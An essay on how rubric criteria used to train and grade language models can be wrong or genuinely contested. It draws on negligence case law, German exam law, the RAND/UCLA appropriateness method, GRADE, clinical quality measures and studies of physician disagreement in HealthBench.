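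The strongest support for graded exercise comes from *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome*, a review published by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It concluded that exercise probably reduces fatigue. In 2023, White, Abbey and colleagues, a group of 51 clinicians and researchers, raised eight objections to NICE's decision in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*. They argue, for example, that the committee preferred surveys and patients' accounts to trial data when it assessed harm, and that it adopted a new definition of the illness that made the trials seem less relevant. They fear that patients will miss out on helpful treatment.

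The committee's chair and vice-chair, with two NICE colleagues, replied in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* (Barry, Kelley and colleagues) that the objections rest on misreadings of the guideline or of how NICE produces guidelines. They were defending their own work or their employer's. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* (2025), another rebuttal, says that many of the critics built their careers on the treatments NICE rejected. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

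Some of the arguments can be checked. White and colleagues say that the trials described graded exercise as negotiated with the patient and dependent on symptoms, and that NICE wrongly took it to require fixed increases. The 2025 rebuttal says that the therapists' manual from PACE, one of the trials, does prescribe fixed increases. Comparing the manuals may settle this point. NICE acknowledged in 2021 that people understand the term "graded exercise therapy" in different ways, so a criterion that reads only "recommends graded exercise therapy" could mean two different treatments.

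Any such check probably won't settle other arguments. According to Cochrane's review, which includes only patients diagnosed under older criteria, people diagnosed in other ways may respond differently. Many older definitions did not require the worsening after exertion that doctors now treat as the central symptom. Specialists can reasonably differ about how far the results apply to today's patients, and about how much weight to give patients' reports of serious harm when the trials are too small or too poorly documented to confirm or exclude it.

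A criterion that rewards or penalizes recommending graded exercise to someone with mild ME/CFS is contested, but one that rewards telling a housebound patient to join a gym is wrong. NICE warns against unsupervised exercise, IQWiG found no suitable trials in severe illness, and White and colleagues defend a therapy that is negotiated and responds to symptoms.

The dispute also shows why informed specialists need to know how old their evidence is. The Cochrane review includes studies only up to May 2014, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Chronic fatigue syndrome*. Hilda Bastian, who led an independent group advising on an update, writes that Cochrane abandoned the update in December 2024 and reissued the old review unchanged as a new version. A specialist who relied on the publication date would think the evidence was a decade newer than it is. Thousands of people have signed a petition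 for the review's withdrawal, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy* (2025). The review's defenders have to address the age of its evidence and patients' reports of harm, though the number of signatures doesn't make the review wrong.

### How one expert's choice becomes a requirement

Many contested criteria come from experts who did not intend to take sides. An expert writes a good answer to the task, and a person or a model turns its contents into criteria. A choice the expert made among several acceptable options can then become a requirement for every answer.

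Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Rubricon* while developing a way to generate rubrics automatically. In one experiment, a model compared a sample response with an expert's reference answer and listed the response's flaws. Another model call turned any flaws the rubric didn't already cover into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choice of solution, so they risked penalizing correct answers that differed from the expert's. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened.

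The human-written answers supplied with HealthBench do not score highly on HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics. Some of those answers may just be brief or incomplete, but the result is still a reason not to assume that one clinician's answer contains everything another clinician would require, or that anything missing from it is unnecessary.

For example, a patient with newly diagnosed high blood pressure asks which drug doctors usually try first. The expert's reference answer suggests amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, and the rubric awards 6 points for naming it. Guidelines reviewed by Bredehorst and colleagues also list diuretics and two other drug classes as possible first choices. If two rollouts suggest amlodipine and two equally good ones suggest a suitable diuretic, the training update makes the diuretic answers less likely.

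Whether this criterion is wrong or contested depends on what its author and other specialists would say about the diuretic. If the author and every other informed specialist would accept the diuretic too, the criterion is wrong to require amlodipine, even though amlodipine is a good recommendation. If the author argues that amlodipine is the better choice for this patient, and a colleague has good reasons to disagree, the criterion is contested. A reviewer who checks only whether the reference answer is correct will miss both problems.

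### Does every dispute have a right answer?

An argument by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin seems to undermine the whole category of contested criteria. In "Hard Cases" (1975), he held that one party to a lawsuit may have a right to win even when no established rule clearly decides the case. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman skill and patience, who finds the principles that best fit and justify the existing law and then decides the case by them. If Dworkin is right, one side in almost every legal dispute is mistaken, and calling a criterion contested means only that nobody has yet worked out which side that is.

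The objection is even stronger for many medical questions, because they are questions of fact. A large enough trial can settle whether statins prolong the lives of healthy 80-year-olds, for example. The objection is weaker where the dispute is about how to weigh a benefit against a harm, because the best choice may depend on what the patient cares about.

But the definition of a contested criterion concerns what informed people can establish now, with the evidence and arguments they have, so it is compatible with there being a right answer. Dworkin accepted that reasonable lawyers would often disagree about hard cases and that no mechanical procedure could prove one of them right. Rubric writers don't have the abilities or the time of Hercules, his ideal judge.

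Such disagreement can persist among people who are reasoning well, for reasons that John Rawls called the burdens of judgment in *Political Liberalism* (1993). The evidence may be conflicting and hard to assess. People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Their concepts may be vague and need interpretation in difficult cases, and their experience of life affects how they judge the evidence. Rawls was explaining disagreements about morality, religion and politics, but most of these reasons also apply to the dispute over exercise therapy. The trials are hard to interpret, the two sides weigh reports of harm differently, and they don't agree on what "graded exercise" means. Clinicians' judgements may also depend on whether they mostly see patients who improved or patients who got worse.

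Rawls's account does not cover every disagreement, because people also disagree through carelessness, bias or self-interest. Someone who wants to protect a bad criterion could call any objection to it a reasonable disagreement. The definition therefore requires reasons that survive scrutiny, and a reviewer has to examine those reasons before accepting that a criterion is contested.

A training reward should therefore rest on what present evidence settles, even if every dispute has a right answer. The advantage formula has no term for how likely a criterion is to be correct, so a confident guess about the law changes the policy as much as a binding judgment does. In 2019, a lawyer in Philadelphia who favoured the narrow reading of the computer crime law held the view that the Supreme Court would adopt in 2021. On Dworkin's view, that lawyer may have been right all along, while philosophers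 who think judges make new law in hard cases would say that the Court settled the matter in 2021. A developer doesn't have to choose between these views, because on either one, nobody in 2019 could justify training a model to tell users in Philadelphia that one reading was certainly the law.

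## How do law and medicine decide whether a departure from a standard is an error?

Courts, exam boards and medical panels have long decided whether a professional who departed from a standard made a mistake or took a defensible view. They designed their tests for lawsuits, exams and clinical guidelines, so a reviewer has to adapt those tests before applying them to a grading criterion.

The statin criterion from the previous section gives 6 points for advising a healthy 80-year-old to start the drug. Suppose a rollout advises against it because trials have included few healthy people of that age, and so gets none of the points. Did the rollout make an error?

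### Responsible opinion in English negligence law

In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis. Some psychiatrists used relaxants routinely, while others avoided them because the drugs carried a small risk of death. Bolam sued, and in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if another body of doctors takes the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

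But the judge added that a doctor may not stubbornly keep using an old technique once substantially the whole of informed medical opinion has turned against it. His examples were doctors who don't believe in anaesthetics or antiseptics. This limit is close to the definition of a wrong criterion as one that no informed specialist would defend.

The House of Lords later made clear that a judge may not find negligence simply by preferring one side's experts. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, doctors had operated on a woman to check for Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and damaged a nerve that controls the vocal cords. She turned out to have tuberculosis. The trial judge preferred the expert who thought the doctors should have waited for a tuberculosis test. Lord Scarman held that this preference did not establish negligence, because an equally competent body of opinion supported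 the operation. It also did not matter that the operation proved unnecessary. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, in *Medi-Clinic v Vermeulen* (2014), likewise accepted that experts may hold diametrically opposed views that are each supported by logical reasoning.

*Bolam* left open whether a practice is acceptable just because a group of respected doctors follows it. The House of Lords answered that question in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had two episodes of serious breathing difficulty in hospital. The senior doctor on call did not come, and Patrick then stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. She argued that her absence had made no difference because she would not have put a tube into his airway anyway. The court therefore had to decide whether withholding the tube would itself have been negligent.

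Eight experts gave evidence, according to Timms Law's *Bolitho Test*. Five said that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three disagreed. One of the three impressed the trial judge most. The judge admitted that the argument for the tube appealed to him as a layman, but he thought that acting on it would mean substituting his own view for the experts'. The House of Lords agreed with him, and the family lost.

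Lord Browne-Wilkinson added to the *Bolam* test a requirement that the supporting expert opinion have a logical basis. Where a decision involves weighing risks against benefits, the experts must have compared them and reached a defensible conclusion. In the passage reproduced in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, he said it would very seldom be right to find a competent expert's genuine view unreasonable.

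Courts sometimes find professionals negligent even when others in their field follow or defend the same practice. Solicitors in Hong Kong used to hand over the money for a property in exchange for a promise that the seller's solicitor would send the documents later. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), a seller's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council found the lender's solicitors negligent, even though nearly all local solicitors did the same, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. In a medical case from 1999, a family doctor had left a man at home after a head injury, and an expert defended this because the chance of bleeding in the skull was very small. The court rejected the defence because a bleed would be disastrous and a hospital could easily have checked for one.

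The statin answer would pass both tests, because the guideline that found too little evidence after age 75 gives it responsible support with a logical basis. The answer is not an error, and a criterion that treats it as one needs review.

A negligence court examines only the conduct of the person it is judging, so applying its test to an answer doesn't show what is wrong with the criterion. A reviewer has to apply the test twice, first to the advice that lost points and then to the advice the criterion demands. If the answer's advice is defensible and the criterion's is not, the criterion is wrong. If both are defensible and their supporters reject each other's advice, the criterion is contested.

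Two other features of the test limit its use for rubrics. *Bolam* sets the standard of an ordinary skilled practitioner, which is the lowest acceptable level of care. A rubric can reasonably give more points to better advice, so an answer that passes *Bolam* may still deserve a mediocre score. Courts also judge doctors by what was known when they acted, as in *Maynard*. That is fair to the doctor, but a developer needs criteria that are correct when the model is trained.

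### What the patient is entitled to hear

Many rubric criteria concern what an answer tells the patient, and English and Scottish law no longer leaves that entirely to professional opinion. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not warned a woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, a risk of about 9 to 10%. The baby was severely injured. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position, or the particular patient, would probably consider significant. As *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) explains, the *Bolam* test no longer governs the duty to advise patients after this decision.

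A rubric author therefore can't justify penalizing a warning about a serious risk by pointing out that many good doctors don't give it, because what matters is whether the patient would want to know.

The *Bolam* test still applies to a doctor's choice of which treatments to discuss. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a cardiologist who had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient with chest pains. The patient was not in pain when she saw him, and he had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, the inflammation around the heart that the drugs might have treated. He died the day after leaving hospital. His family argued that the court should decide for itself which treatments were reasonable alternatives. The judges refused, because a doctor would then have to present treatments she considered unsuitable, and long lists of options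 might make it harder for patients to decide.

In the judgment's example, ten treatments are possible, and a responsible body of doctors would consider each one. If the doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body agrees with her, she must discuss those four and may leave out the other six. She must also mention the option of no treatment if that is reasonable.

On this reasoning, a criterion that deducts points for leaving out one of the other six would penalize acceptable advice. But the rule suits a single doctor better than it suits a language model. A patient whose doctor leaves out a treatment may hear about it from another doctor. If training teaches a widely used model to leave it out, a great many people get the same incomplete advice.

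### How many specialists make a school of thought?

In *Bolitho*, the support of three out of eight experts was enough for the doctor's defence, and the House of Lords did not set a minimum. American states have a similar defence, often called the two-schools-of-thought doctrine, and some give more weight to how many doctors support the practice.

In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reviewed a case about a leg operation in which the surgeon had repeatedly tightened and released a tourniquet to keep blood out of the area. The patient was left with nerve damage and a foot he couldn't lift properly. Experts disagreed about the technique. The trial judge told the jury that the surgeon was not liable if a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported his choice, and the jury found for the surgeon.

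The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because that instruction left out the number of supporters. Doctors now have the defence only if "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" in the field advocate the treatment. A small minority isn't enough, but they don't need a majority, and the court declined to give a figure. It relied partly on an earlier case in which an expert conceded that a small respected body of doctors would delay antibiotics for a suspected tear in the gullet, while the great majority would not. That concession was not enough for the defence. Arizona and Florida, by contrast, accept support from a "respectable minority".

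The doctor has to prove that the second school exists, but this is not meant to be hard. If an expert gives factual reasons for believing that a considerable number of colleagues agree, the question goes to the jury. Justice Zappala thought the trial judge should decide whether two schools exist instead.

Under this rule, the statin criterion would probably have a legitimate alternative, since many doctors hesitate to start statins in patients aged 80. The rule works badly for new ideas. In the mid-1980s, for example, the bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers had too few supporters to count as a school of thought.

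Pennsylvania's judges relied on the number of respected supporters an approach had, rather than its merits, because they didn't want lay jurors to decide which surgeons understood surgery better. Justice McDermott wrote that without such a rule an isolated expert could set his own belief against the experience of the profession. Specialists who review a rubric have less need to count supporters because they can examine an isolated colleague's reasons directly. A lack of other support for a criterion is still a sensible warning sign.

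Winning this defence doesn't prove that experts disagree. As described in *Jones*, the doctrine applies both when some experts approve a treatment and others recommend something else, and when experts agree that several treatments are acceptable. The surgeon isn't liable in either situation, so the court doesn't need to distinguish them. A rubric reviewer does, because a criterion that requires one treatment, such as amlodipine for high blood pressure, may be contested in the first situation but is wrong in the second.

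### The answer latitude of German exam candidates

German examination law is closer to rubric grading than negligence law is, because it deals with people who score written answers. German law graduates take state exams in which they write long opinions on invented cases, and examiners mark each one from 0 to 18 points. The result can end a legal career, so candidates often sue.

Until 1991, exam candidates in Germany had little chance of overturning an examiner's view of the law. According to Rozek (2023), in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, the Federal Administrative Court left even the question of whether an answer was right or wrong to the examiner's discretion. The court denied that any general principle prohibited marking a correct answer wrong. Judges stepped in only when the examiner's opinion was so far outside any reasonable range that the result was plainly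 untenable.

The Federal Constitutional Court ended this practice on 17 April 1991. It held that where a question leaves room for different views, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. The court called this room the candidate's *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. It derived the rule from the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation, reasoning that a candidate shouldn't lose access to a profession because an examiner takes the other side in a scholarly debate. Judges now check whether the answer was defensible, with help from expert witnesses if necessary.

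On the same day, the court applied the principle to multiple-choice exams for medical students. If an answer agrees with established medical knowledge that was already in the specialist literature and reasonably accessible to candidates, examiners may not mark it wrong, even if it differs from the answer key.

Latitude protects a candidate's conclusion from being marked wrong, but a weakly argued solution may still earn fewer points than a strong one, as Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers. Rozek adds that a candidate can defend a respectable minority view with bad or incomplete reasons.

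A later case shows the limit of the rule. A candidate had failed the written part of the second state exam in Hamburg. In two of the papers, he had to advise a client as a lawyer would and cover every legal question that could matter to them. The examiners criticized him for leaving out several possible grounds for a claim in one paper and for not discussing in the other whether a neighbourhood football pitch normally belongs in a residential area. He argued that the completeness of his answers was a legal question on which judges should make the final decision.

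The Federal Administrative Court disagreed in a 2018 decision, which the state's attorneys in Bavaria published with a commentary (Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, *Prüfungsrecht*). Judges fully review an examiner's opinion that a statement about the law is wrong, because they can compare it with the state of scholarship. They have no such standard for what a particular exam question requires, how persuasive an argument is, how well the answer is organized or how much each point should count. The examiner decides these matters, and judges check only that the examiner read the script correctly, applied the same standards to every candidate, ignored irrelevant matters and avoided contradictions.

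This distinction helps sort the criteria in a rubric. The statin criterion expresses a position on a medical question, so under the strict rule an examiner couldn't mark a well-argued answer against the drug as wrong. A criterion that gives 3 points for asking about the patient's other medicines is mostly a decision about what the task requires. German judges would accept it if it reflected a reasonable reading of the question, even if another doctor would have left it out.

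They would be less tolerant of some of the faults in HealthBench. One rubric contradicts itself by both rewarding and penalizing the same advice about an antidepressant. Another, on leg cramps, rewards certain advice and also deducts points for omitting it. This resembles another practice that German law forbids. If an early mistake makes later steps wrong, the examiner may not penalize the candidate again for those steps. The rubric instead counts a single omission twice within one step, but the same objection to double counting applies.

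Three things change when the "candidate" is a policy in training. First, if examiners may give a defensible view fewer points, even a small deduction trains the policy away from that view. Suppose two rollouts take the examiner's preferred view and earn 15 of 18 points, while two equally well-argued rollouts take the opposing view and earn 13. All four would receive the grade "good" on the German scale, but in GRPO the first two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1, as in the Osaka example.

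Discretion over the weights also has a different effect in AI training than in exams. German law lets each examiner set personal standards because its main purpose is to ensure equal treatment of candidates who sit the same exam. An AI model learns from the rubrics of hundreds of specialists, and applying each rubric consistently does not reconcile their priorities.

Finally, somebody has to recognize a defensible answer that the rubric's author didn't foresee. A German examiner reads every script and must reconsider the mark when a candidate raises a substantial objection. In training, a language model usually does the marking and no candidate objects. Nagl found no evidence that anyone had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternative solutions. One study he reviews gives some reason for concern. Three Thai bar examiners had disagreed about essays where the grading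 rules gave no guidance. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading.

### A numerical rule for nine panellists

Medicine has tried to decide this before anyone is sued or graded. In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to find out how often American doctors operated on patients who didn't need it. Trials covered only a fraction of the patients doctors saw, so the researchers devised a way to combine the available evidence with the opinions of a panel.

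The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method starts with a review of the evidence and a list of clinical situations, sometimes hundreds of them, each defined by details such as age, symptoms and test results. A panel, typically of nine doctors from different specialties, rates how appropriate a treatment is in each situation from 1 to 9. A treatment is appropriate if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. The panellists first rate alone. They then meet, see how their colleagues voted, discuss the differences and rate again, without being asked to reach a consensus.

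A treatment counts as appropriate if the panel's median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if the panel disagrees, the treatment counts as uncertain whatever the median is. A panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

Here are three invented panels that rate starting a statin in a healthy 80-year-old:

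| Panel | Ratings | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain, with disagreement |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 2 | 5 | Appropriate |
| C | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Uncertain, without disagreement |

Panel A is divided, so the statin criterion might be contested. Panel C's rating is also "uncertain", but nobody on it feels strongly either way. If Panel C's ratings reflect what informed specialists think, a criterion that withholds 6 points from anyone who doesn't recommend the drug is probably wrong, since no member would insist on it.

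Panels A and B differ by a single point from a single doctor, and yet one result is "uncertain" and the other "appropriate". The method's manual, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), also gives a rule for panels of any size. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a limit:

limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the midpoint between the two percentiles from 5)

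For panel A, with linear interpolation, the percentiles are 3.8 and 7.6. The distance is 3.8 and the midpoint is 5.7, so the limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 3.4. The distance exceeds the limit, so there is disagreement. For panel B, the percentiles are 4.4 and 7.6, the distance is 3.2 and the limit is 3.85, so there is no disagreement. The second rule gives the same answers here, and it still has the problem of a sharp cut-off.

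Verdicts on whether surgery was unnecessary can depend on who is on the panel. Shekelle and colleagues (1998) convened three separate panels for operations to restore blood flow to the heart and three for hysterectomy. They measured agreement between panels using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement about which patients had received unnecessary surgery was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 for the heart operations and 0.51 for hysterectomy. The panels agreed much better, at 0.83, about which patients needed a heart operation and had not had one. Other studies found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it more favourably than other doctors do, so a developer could change the verdict on a criterion by changing the mix of specialties on the panel.

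The method also separates appropriateness from necessity, which rubric authors easily confuse. After a panel has rated a treatment appropriate, it can rate whether the treatment is also *necessary*, meaning that it would be improper for a doctor not to offer it. Many appropriate treatments aren't necessary. If two drugs are both appropriate, for example, a doctor may prescribe either. A criterion that deducts points for leaving out a treatment, or awards points only for including it, should be used only when the treatment is necessary, not just appropriate.

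The ratings can't show why the panel is divided. The three low votes in panel A might come from geriatricians with good arguments or from doctors who missed a recent trial. The discussion between rounds is meant to uncover such differences, but the final ratings don't show whether it did.

### Strong and conditional recommendations

Most guideline writers now use GRADE, a system for rating evidence and recommendations that an international working group has developed since 2000. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence, from high to very low, separately from the strength of the recommendation, which is either strong or conditional (some guidelines write "weak"). A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, or the reverse, for nearly all patients. It makes a conditional one when the balance is close, the evidence is limited or patients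 are likely to want different things.

According to the working group, nearly all informed patients would want a strongly recommended treatment, so health authorities can measure quality of care by how often doctors follow the recommendation. Most informed patients would also want a conditionally recommended treatment, but many would not. A doctor who often departs from a conditional recommendation may therefore be practising well, and the group advises against using adherence to score doctors in these cases. Authorities could still check whether doctors discussed the options with their patients.

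This rule would disqualify many rubric criteria that appear well supported. A guideline that suggests considering a statin after age 75 does not justify withholding points from an answer that advises against one. The rubric writer could instead award points for explaining that the benefit is uncertain and asking what matters to the patient.

A conditional recommendation does not make a criterion contested, because every specialist may agree that the choice depends on the patient's wishes. In that case, a criterion that requires one option regardless of those wishes is wrong, since nobody disputes that the other option is also acceptable. Two guideline groups can also make strong recommendations that contradict each other, and a reader could not tell from either group's label that there was a dispute.

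A recommendation can also be labeled "strong" when the evidence for it is weak. Alexander and colleagues (2014) examined guidelines that the World Health Organization published between 2007 and 2012. Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. GRADE permits this in a few situations, such as when a treatment might save a patient who would probably die without it, but a later review by the same group found that most of the 160 did not fit any of these situations. Even a well-founded strong recommendation allows for exceptions, such as the 87-year-old woman whose swelling came from diltiazem.

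### Doctors scored on faulty measures

For decades, health systems have evaluated doctors in a way that resembles rubric training. They choose a few statements about good care, count how often doctors comply, and publish the results or adjust payments. These programs are an imperfect guide to what training does to a language model because a doctor, unlike a model, can refuse to follow a measure they think is foolish. But they do show how reasonable experts come to write bad criteria and what it takes to detect them.

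*Time Out* (MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem, 2018) reports an American College of Physicians committee's review of 86 measures for general internal medicine that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, was using to adjust doctors' pay. The committee used a modified version of the RAND/UCLA method to rate each measure on its importance, appropriateness, supporting evidence, precise wording and feasibility. It judged 32 measures valid (37%), 30 not valid (35%) and 24 of uncertain validity (28%). For 19 of the 30 invalid measures, it found too little evidence that following them would help patients.

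The College represents doctors whom Medicare scores on these measures, which gives it a reason to be critical. Its committee also rejected measures for faults that have no counterpart in a rubric, such as the burden of collecting data. So the 35% is weak evidence of how many rubric criteria are wrong. The more important finding is that the committee rejected measures that had been through formal development and review, with far more time spent on each than a physician spends on one line of a HealthBench rubric.

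The best-known faulty measure concerned antibiotics for pneumonia. Houck and colleagues (2004) analysed the records of 13,771 Medicare patients aged 65 or over who were admitted with pneumonia and had not yet taken antibiotics. Of those who received an antibiotic within four hours of arriving, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those who waited longer. Medicare began publishing the percentage of pneumonia patients each hospital gave antibiotics within four hours.

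The study was observational, and patients treated late may differ from others in ways that also affect survival. For example, some have unusual symptoms that make pneumonia hard to recognize. The measure also applied to younger adults, whom the study had not included. Above all, it timed treatment from the patient's arrival, not from when a doctor could reasonably have made the diagnosis. The measure excluded people who turned out not to have pneumonia, so hospitals lost nothing by giving them antibiotics.

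Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003, before the rule took hold there, with those admitted in 2005. Among the 518 patients in the study, the percentage treated within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, while the percentage whose final diagnosis confirmed pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Doctors seemed to be diagnosing pneumonia sooner but less accurately.

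A national study did not find the same effect. Friedberg and colleagues (2009) used survey data on about 13,000 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before hospitals reported their scores and 11% afterwards, and antibiotic prescribing also hardly changed. Both results could be right, because some hospitals may have responded much more than others, which a national average would hide. But both studies only compare periods before and after the rule, and the evidence of harm comes mainly from individual hospitals.

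Medicare extended the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure. The tests in this section would have made it easy to fault from the start. Few infectious disease specialists would have said that a patient with an unclear X-ray must have antibiotics within four hours, whatever the doctor suspects. Prompt treatment of *recognized* pneumonia was never in doubt, but the measure applied that advice to a larger group of patients, which is a scope error.

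Doctors track long-term blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes using a test called HbA1c, and for years many assumed that lower was better. The ACCORD trial tested this by randomly assigning 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to aim for an HbA1c below 6% or between 7% and 7.9%. The researchers stopped treating patients to the lower target early, in 2008, because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the other group.

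In April 2009, almost a year after those results appeared, the United Kingdom lowered the target in its payment scheme for family doctors from 7.5% to 7%, then restored it to 7.5% in 2011. In the United States, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which scores health plans, had also adopted a measure based on 7%. After the trial, it limited that measure to patients without certain risks and added a looser one at 8%.

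ACCORD's intensive group aimed much lower than 7%, so the trial does not show that the 7% measures killed anyone. A second large trial, ADVANCE, assigned 11,140 patients to a target of 6.5% or to standard care. The intensive group had no increase in deaths and had fewer kidney complications. The clearer danger is to frail patients, in whom treatment can push blood sugar low enough to cause falls, confusion or worse. Tseng and colleagues (2014) studied 205,857 American veterans who took insulin or drugs with similar risks and who were 75 or older or had dementia or poor kidney function. Half of them had an HbA1c below 7%. We can't tell from the study how many of their doctors were responding to a target, but a measure that counts every result below 7% as a success would have scored that half as well treated.

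Specialists still disagree about the right HbA1c target for everyone else. In 2018 the American College of Physicians advised aiming for between 7% and 8% in most patients with type 2 diabetes. The American Diabetes Association, which had read the same trials, objected and kept its general recommendation of below 7% for many adults, citing long-term protection of the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A criterion that rewards a target below 7% is therefore contested for an otherwise healthy 55-year-old and wrong for an 82-year-old with dementia who takes insulin.

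## Does disagreement among experts show that a criterion is contested?

The two American bodies that disagree about blood-sugar targets have published their reasons, so a reviewer can weigh them. Most rubric criteria have no such record. Often the only evidence of disagreement is an agreement figure, such as the percentage of cases in which two experts gave the same verdict, and a low figure is not enough to show that the criteria are contested.

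Experts can disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion or about whether the criterion is right. In the Osaka case, graders would agree almost perfectly on whether an answer names 911, but the criterion is still wrong. A cardiologist and a geriatrician would also agree that an answer advising an 80-year-old against a statin earns none of the 6 points for recommending one, but disagree about whether it should lose those points. Conversely, graders who all approve of a criterion that rewards "clearly" explaining when to seek urgent care may disagree about which answers meet it, because they have different ideas of what is clear.

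Most published figures measure agreement on verdicts. Examples include Kaul and Khurshid's finding that two clinicians disagreed in about 25% of cases, and the results of the largest study of HealthBench's physicians.

### What splits HealthBench's physicians

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

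The researchers estimated that the physician doing the grading accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. The other 81.8% depends on the individual case.

That last figure includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between answers they agree on, since some answers meet a criterion and others don't. When two people grade each case, the average variance within a case is half the split rate, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for roughly three-fifths of it.

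Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for factors that would predict a split. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. Discarding the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Physicians split most often over answers of middling quality, but this partly results from the method, because the researchers used the same verdicts to measure quality.

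Missing information was one of the few factors that made a clear difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. The table compares the three groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
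| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Missing context could cause experts to disagree. If a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a ten-year-old, and they will judge the same reassuring answer differently. Adding the age would probably end the disagreement.

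Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling such gaps could reduce disagreement, and that medical ambiguity is not its main cause. The effect is modest, since the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. The comparison also doesn't adjust for which criteria physicians applied to each group of conversations. That could matter, because physicians split on 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 19.2% of cases about expressing uncertainty.

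These results don't show that contested criteria are rare. The physicians judged answers against the criteria without being asked whether the criteria were right. Where medicine is unsettled, a sensible criterion rewards answers that acknowledge the uncertainty, and two physicians on opposite sides of the dispute can agree that an answer does so. All the verdicts also concern 34 consensus criteria, which physicians had approved as a group. The study doesn't cover the thousands of criteria that were each written by one physician for one conversation, which are more likely to contain one specialist's contested opinion.

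The biggest limitation is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every split is one against one. If a share *p* of all physicians would say that an answer meets a criterion, two physicians chosen at random will split with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* were 0.87 in every case, they would split in about 22.6% of cases. They would split in 22.5% of cases if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. With only two graders per case, we therefore can't distinguish a little dissent on every case from deep division on almost half of them.

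Also, no physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't separate firm opinions from momentary ones. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who reread biopsies of atypical breast tissue gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time.

### Asking experts about the criteria

A more direct approach is to show experts the criteria and ask whether they are right. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) did this for a collection of 1,100 law and finance tasks from the company Scale AI, with 19,356 criteria written by practising professionals. Specialists who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", according to whether it was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and gave a short written reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, close to the share that both reviewers passed in JHealthBench-L.

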